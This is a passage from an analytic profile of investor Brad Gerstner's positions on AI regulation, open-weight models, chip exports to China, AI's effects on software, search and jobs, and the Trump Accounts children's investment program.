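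Gerstner disagreed most clearly with the administration over chip sales to China. In April 2025, he defended Nvidia's sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier US export limits, after the administration began requiring a license for each sale. The administration has since moved toward his position.

### Regulatory capture and open-weight models

In July 2026 Gerstner published a post backing Sacks and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy built on fear, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve established companies, often by burdening their competitors. Sacks argues that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would drive out startups and open-weight models, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Bill Gurley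 of BG2 made a similar charge against Anthropic in May, according to Shortform (2026).

The charge is plausible for some possible rules. Suppose a law required developers to monitor how people used their models and to withdraw any that proved dangerous. Anthropic could comply because customers reach its models through servers it controls, but a company that had published its model's weights could not monitor or withdraw the copies on other people's machines. The law would in effect ban powerful open-weight models.

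Safety advocates accept that description, but they see the inability to comply as the danger itself, not as a reason for an exemption, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. Fortune also responded to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety regulation. The two sides disagree about how dangerous such models are likely to become, and a theory about Anthropic's motives cannot settle that question.

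Existing state laws give less support to the charge that Anthropic backs regulation to crush small rivals. Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on large companies like Anthropic and not on startups, which is the reverse of what a company with that aim would want.

Some outside observers share part of Sacks's suspicion. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. But if the labs cannot be trusted to propose the rules, that is a reason for someone independent to write them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks has instead argued that developers should be responsible for the safety of their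 own technology.

Gerstner's post went against one of his interests, because rules that shut out Anthropic's competitors would have made Altimeter's stake in Anthropic more valuable. But he also had something to gain, since open-weight models run on Nvidia's chips too. On balance, the post is modest evidence that he believes the argument.

### The warnings of September 2026

According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading companies. Trump rejected calls for more oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026) and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

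Insider Monkey published Gerstner's response on September 16 in *Brad Gerstner Says Latest ‘Negativity’ Around AI is ‘Political Agenda’*. He was probably referring to technology executives' warnings about safety, since the article linked his remark to them, but "negativity" could also cover the campaign against data centers. It isn't clear whose agenda he meant.

If he did mean the safety warnings, the remark is hard to defend. Lichtenberg noted that people more senior had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, under presidents of both parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, reported that leaders of all the major AI companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Gerstner has invested in both of those companies. The public's fears do not follow party lines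 either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford cited a poll in which 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity.

His earlier remarks about doomers do not answer these warnings either. In November 2025 he was arguing about jobs and electricity bills. Coxon and Amodei were worried that companies were building systems that could threaten society as a whole, which AI could do even if it were good for employment.

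Gerstner accepted that models need some outside check. At the All-In Summit he endorsed Elon Musk's proposal for peer review but warned against repeating past mistakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk had suggested in July that the leading labs hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* that by September Musk wanted rival companies to test each other's models before release.

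Rival labs have the expertise to test a frontier model and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to delay a competitor's release, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon review their own models. The plan is in tension with Gerstner's complaint about regulatory capture, because it would let established companies judge newcomers. A startup with a powerful open-weight model might need approval from Anthropic, which Sacks accuses of trying to eliminate such models. Altimeter also owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, all likely reviewers.

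### The argument for selling chips to China

Export controls are US rules that limit which technologies companies may sell to particular countries. Gerstner has called trying to keep China from frontier AI "a losing strategy." He starts from the premise that China can already build advanced models, and the best-known evidence for this is the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning tasks. The company said it had trained the underlying model for about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, less capable chips made for the Chinese market. That figure left out earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Even so, DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the leading American labs despite US export controls.

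Jensen Huang argued to Gerstner on BG2 in September 2025 that if Nvidia could not sell chips in China, Chinese companies would buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei would use the money to improve its chips. He said programmers would write their software for those chips, and other countries might adopt them. Huang therefore wanted American companies to compete in China.

Gerstner concludes that the United States should win by moving faster, which connects to his argument about state laws. In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and cited American state regulations and limits on power. The All-In Podcast hosts recounted that Nvidia then issued a milder statement that China was "nanoseconds behind." Gerstner shares Huang's general view. He wants both faster construction and fewer obstacles to Nvidia's sales, and has had a large investment in the company.

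### Computing power as China's constraint

Defenders of export controls reply that Chinese labs lack computing power most. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's efficiency is consistent with his claim, because a lab that can do more with each chip would also gain more from extra chips.

Gerstner's own view that a shortage of computing limits American labs' revenue supports this reply. Altman told him on BG2 that a tenfold increase in computing would bring "a lot more revenue." Chips should be just as valuable to a Chinese lab. The H20 has only about 15% of the raw speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, but its memory is faster, which makes it useful for inference. Gerstner expects inference to drive the industry's growth, so by his reasoning H20 sales to China matter a good deal.

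Huang's prediction about Huawei also has a weakness. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei was short of manufacturing capacity, and it could not use extra revenue to buy the advanced chipmaking machines that other export controls keep out of China. Renewed sales also did not make China dependent on Nvidia. When Washington allowed H20 exports again in the summer of 2025, in return for 15% of the revenue, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips.

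Whether the controls are a losing strategy depends on their goal. They have failed to keep China from building advanced AI, as Gerstner says. They may still keep China some months behind and limit how many people and companies its AI can serve. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress is fast.

China competes best in open-weight models. Palihapitiya noted in November 2025 that the American coding tool Cursor was using a Chinese one. A year later the Republican chairs of two House committees called such reliance a security risk and recommended building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Gerstner's support for open-weight models fits that recommendation. His case for them is stronger than his case for chip sales, because American open models could win developers from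 Chinese ones without supplying China with computing power.

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia export the H200 to China, a decision Lawfare discussed alongside the order on state laws. The H200 has more than six times the raw speed of the H20, but the decision excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Lange, the rules still troubled Gerstner as an investor in November 2026, when he called them a headwind for Nvidia's business. Rules that protected the American lead would also reduce Nvidia's sales.

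Smuggling weakens the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, less than two weeks after Nvidia reinstated him, he told the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

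The 140,000 smuggled chips are few beside the millions that Nvidia sells each year, so the controls were still keeping most of its advanced chips out of China. Gerstner could cite the smuggling as proof that the controls do not work, but buyers who accept the cost and legal risk of smuggled chips evidently cannot get enough computing in other ways. Better enforcement would reduce the smuggling, whereas legal sales of the same chips would give Chinese labs more computing at a lower price.

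## Who he expects to gain or lose from AI

Gerstner expects the losers from AI to include established technology companies and a great many workers. "There are losers in the game of human progress," he said on a podcast in November 2023 (Mollman, 2023, *Altimeter CEO Brad Gerstner warns AI will cause ‘the largest displacement’*). He campaigned for a law that gives American children shares as partial compensation.

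### Business software

In December 2024 Nadella told Gerstner and Gurley on BG2 that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, would take over much of the work of business software. A typical business application is a database with rules on top, such as an invoicing program that stores bills and sends a reminder when one is overdue. Nadella expected agents to apply such rules themselves, across many databases at once, and companies to then start replacing the underlying systems. According to *Microsoft CEO* (Fisher, 2024), he said the "notion that business applications exist" could then "collapse." Nadella said Microsoft was pushing this change in Dynamics, its own line of business applications.

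The forecast was Nadella's, and coverage of the episode doesn't report whether Gerstner agreed with it, though his later remarks are consistent with it. 许 reported that at the All-In Summit in September 2026, Gerstner said general software shares had hardly moved, while Dell's had risen fivefold in five years and those of the memory maker SK Hynix ninefold in 18 months. He therefore sees the suppliers of computing as the winners so far.

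Flat share prices are not a collapse, though. Ivan Landabaso, a partner at the investment firm JME Ventures, responded to Nadella that moving the rules into AI would be slow and that old systems would persist. Software companies can also sell their own agents. Cloud Wars expected Nadella's comments to help Salesforce more than Microsoft in the short run, because Salesforce was promoting agents so heavily. Customers who write their own software may be a bigger threat. Latent Space noted in 2026 that AI had greatly changed the choice between building software and buying it.

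### Google search and "Google 2005"

Insider Monkey's undated *Brad Gerstner on Alphabet (GOOG)* says that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Gerstner became one of the best-known investors to call AI a threat to Google's search business, but that he later became more positive about the company. At a 2024 conference he argued that traditional web search was on its way out, according to Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*. That December the BG2 hosts asked Nadella whether Google and Bing could keep growing their search businesses in an "age of answers," according to dasarpai's unofficial list of the questions, *Satya Nadella with BG2*. LongPort reported that Nadella thought agents would replace search engines.

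Google's sales had not borne out the warning three years after ChatGPT's release. In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's revenue grew 17%, excluding currency changes, and search revenue beat analysts' estimates by 3%, according to Stock Market Nerd. Search could still decline. Altimeter has repeatedly bought and sold Alphabet shares, so its trades don't clearly show what Gerstner expects.

By November 2026 he was using Google's history to make a different prediction. "This is Google 2005," he said on CNBC, three days before the Anthropic share offering in which Altimeter had ordered shares. He said about 20 search engines had disappeared by 2004, leaving one company to capture 99% of the gains. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to "capture the lion's share of the economic value" in the same way, Lange reported.

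Google's victory in search was much less obvious in 2005 than Gerstner remembers, when Yahoo and Microsoft together still handled close to half of American searches. That may still help his argument, since rivals that look strong today could fade as Yahoo did.

Google's growth is the obvious problem with the comparison. Lange pointed out that its cloud revenue had risen 103% to $31 billion in a quarter and that its Gemini assistant had reached a billion users. At their autumn pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $30 billion a quarter, though Google Cloud's total includes ordinary services such as data storage. Anthropic is also a Google Cloud customer, so Google can profit from its success. Anthropic's computing contracts accounted for a big part of the 55% jump in the cloud unit's order backlog, to $240 billion, in the last quarter of 2025. Gemini's billion users are weaker evidence,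 because Google can offer the assistant to people who already use its phones and search engine, and many Gemini users pay nothing.

The economics of AI models may also differ from those of search. More users gave Google more data to improve its results and attracted more advertisers, which reinforced its lead. But a business that buys tokens can use several models and move work to a cheaper one. Gerstner acknowledged at the summit that fear of open models catching up had helped lower expectations for AI shares over the summer.

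The two labs could also beat every rival and still not receive most of the value. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was about three times the labs' combined quarterly run rate. For Gerstner to be right, the labs would have to keep much more of what customers spend on AI and pass less to their computing suppliers.

### Workers

Gerstner predicted in the 2023 podcast that AI would cause "the largest displacement of human labor in the history of capitalism." He expected companies to hire much more slowly than in the previous 20 years, not to lay off half their staff. For example, he said, a company whose engineers become 50% more productive while its revenue grows 20% would not need to hire more engineers. Jensen Huang argued at about the same time that AI would probably create jobs, since successful companies hire people to pursue new ideas.

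Gerstner later sounded more cheerful. "Disruption is not destruction, it's evolution," he said in an undated interview, Fox News' *Altimeter Capital CEO on AI impact*, and in November 2025 he dismissed the claim that AI was causing layoffs. He reconciles the two positions by distinguishing firing people from not hiring them. In September 2026 he said that companies using AI weren't trying to get rid of everyone, only recruiting more slowly. His forecast has therefore changed less than his tone, since graduates who can't find a first job because companies have stopped hiring also lose out.

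His engineering example also depends on fast growth. If engineers become 50% more productive, a company growing 20% a year needs a little over two years to absorb the gain before it must hire again, while one growing 5% a year needs more than eight. Most companies grow at closer to 5%, so their managers would be much more tempted to cut jobs.

Slower hiring should raise profits. Gerstner said at the summit that Nasdaq companies' profit margins had widened by about 0.38 percentage points a year from 2015 to 2025, and that AI was raising the rate to more than 1 point. If a company with a 20% profit margin grew its revenue 10%, its profit would grow about 12% at the old rate of widening and 15.5% at the new one.

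He said, for example, that Uber planned to keep growing about 20% a year without adding employees, and that the data company Snowflake expected growth of about 30% with a frozen headcount. Altimeter was one of Snowflake's largest shareholders when he spoke to Gil in 2023.

Uber's results fit the claim. Its operating margin rose from 11.5% to 13.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Barchart. But AI may not be the reason. Most of Uber's drivers are contractors, so the company can carry more passengers without adding employees. Its president said in May that the link between AI and the results Uber wanted was "not there yet," according to Fortune (2026). Its technology chief later said, however, that AI costs had fallen as more staff used the tools.

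Evidence from the wider market is less favorable. Fortune reported that the margins of the "Magnificent Seven," the largest American technology companies, rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026. Several of them sell AI chips or computing, so part of that gain came from other companies' spending on AI rather than from slower hiring. Margins in the rest of the S&P 500 grew by only 10%, according to Fortune. On a typical margin of 12%, that would be 1.2 points in three years, about the rate Gerstner gives for the decade before.

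Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in July 2026 that productivity gains from AI were still years away. The evidence on jobs is thinner, but Latent Space described companies having difficult conversations about layoffs, which suggests that some will go further than a hiring freeze. Gerstner's account seems to fit a few fast-growing technology companies better than the economy as a whole.

### From Invest America to Trump Accounts

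In 2023, Gerstner was already promoting his remedy, Invest America, under which the federal government would put $1,000 into a private investment account for every child born in the country. If young Americans were going to suffer the downside of AI, he said, "they need to experience some of the upside." He traces the idea to his childhood in Syracuse, Indiana, where his father's auto-parts business went bankrupt in the 1980s (Gerber, 2026, *Hoosier native Brad Gerstner is the architect of Trump Accounts*).

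Congress created the accounts in the 2025 tax and spending law and named them after the president. According to his Milken Institute biography, Gerstner wrote the Invest America Act, and a former employer told Gerber that he had campaigned without lobbyists.

Children under 18 with Social Security numbers can have an account, but the government pays the $1,000 only to citizens born from 2025 through 2028. The money must go into funds that track an index of US shares and charge no more than 0.1% a year (Feldman 2026, *Investing in Kids and Country*). With rare exceptions, nobody can withdraw it until the child turns 18, when the account becomes an ordinary retirement account. Families and friends can add up to $5,000 a year. Employers can contribute up to $2,500, which counts toward that limit (Ramesh 2026, *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions*).

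Wealthy donors have provided much of the money so far. Michael and Susan Dell promised more than $6 billion, and Gerstner pledged up to $100 million to give $250 to each Indiana child under five with an account. On November 25, 2026, Elon Musk promised two SpaceX shares to every American child, worth about $18 billion in total or $255 per child, according to *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026). In July, Gerstner had predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within 12 months, according to *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts* (Bennett, 2026). The Dell and SpaceX pledges total about a quarter of that.

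Parents have been slower to respond. They opened roughly 10 million accounts after the launch on July 4, 2026, and the Treasury created another 60 million automatically on October 1, according to *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* (Greene, 2026). But an adult must still claim an automatic account and separately request the $1,000. By early December about 1.7 million children had received the money, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in *Trump Accounts* (EconoTimes, 2026). In a September survey, 55% of eligible parents had heard of the accounts.

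The number is rising, and parents claimed nearly a million accounts in the last five days of November. Experience in Maine suggests many will still miss out, since only about 40% of families enrolled in a similar state grant when they had to apply. The government could avoid this by paying the $1,000 automatically.

### What $1,000 can do

The table shows what a newborn's $1,000 would become by age 18 if shares returned 6% a year after inflation, slightly less than the long-run average for American shares. It assumes the family contributes at the end of each year, and it ignores fees and taxes.

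| Family's yearly contribution | Total paid in by family | Balance at 18, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,850 |
| $600 | $10,800 | $21,400 |
| $5,000 | $90,000 | $157,400 |

One objection is that $2,850, about two and a half weeks' pay for a typical full-time American worker, would not replace much lost income. The timing is also poor, because the first children to receive the $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043. A worker who loses a job to AI in 2027 gets nothing from the program, and neither does a graduate who can't find work.

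The accounts could also widen the wealth gap that Gerstner cites as a reason for them. Families need $5,000 a year to spare to contribute the maximum, and a child whose parents do so ends up with 55 times as much as one whose parents add nothing. Gifts of $250 aimed at particular places or age groups help, but they do little to close a gap of more than $150,000.

Gerstner replies that even a modest investment can change a person's life if it has time to compound. He also expects the accounts to teach children about investing by letting them watch their own money grow. The argument about compounding is stronger over a whole life than over 18 years. The $1,000 would grow to about $33,000 in today's money if it were left alone until age 60 at the same return. That would be a useful addition to a pension but would do little for someone out of work at 30.

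Index funds may also miss part of the gain that Gerstner wants children to share. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while the company was still private. Altimeter benefited from that rise, but ordinary index funds could not buy the shares. If Gerstner is right that two labs will take most of the value, much of it may already have gone to their early investors. Children's accounts can still benefit from later growth if their index funds add Anthropic's shares.

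### Public stakes in AI companies

In July 2026 Gerstner set out conditions for giving the public a stake in AI companies. Contributions should be voluntary and go into citizens' own accounts, and the government should never own the shares. There is a good argument for the last condition, because a government that owned part of Anthropic would make money when Anthropic did, so it would have a reason to regulate the company leniently.

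Senator Bernie Sanders would instead require companies to share ownership. His 2019 presidential campaign proposed that large companies give their workers at least 2% of their stock each year until employees owned at least 20%. "Democratic Employee Ownership Funds" would hold the shares, and employees would receive dividends and voting rights. In October 2025 he also called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a "robot tax" on large corporations to help workers harmed by AI. Sanders argues that workers are entitled to a share of the gains from new technology, whereas Gerstner leaves companies and their owners to decide how much to give.

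Employee ownership would not reach many of the people Gerstner worries about. The frontier labs have few employees for their size, and most of them are already well paid. Someone Uber never hired would get no Uber shares. A robot tax could help that person directly, but it would be hard to decide which companies owe it, because a company that stops hiring, as Gerstner expects, has not visibly replaced anyone.

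The SpaceX pledge shows how his voluntary approach can work in practice. Musk chose the amount, and his own half of the gift will wait until restrictions on selling his shares end in June 2027, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026). SpaceX will issue new shares for the other half, which slightly reduces every existing shareholder's portion of the company. The other shareholders, including Altimeter if it still holds its stake, will therefore help pay for Musk's voluntary gift whether they want to or not.
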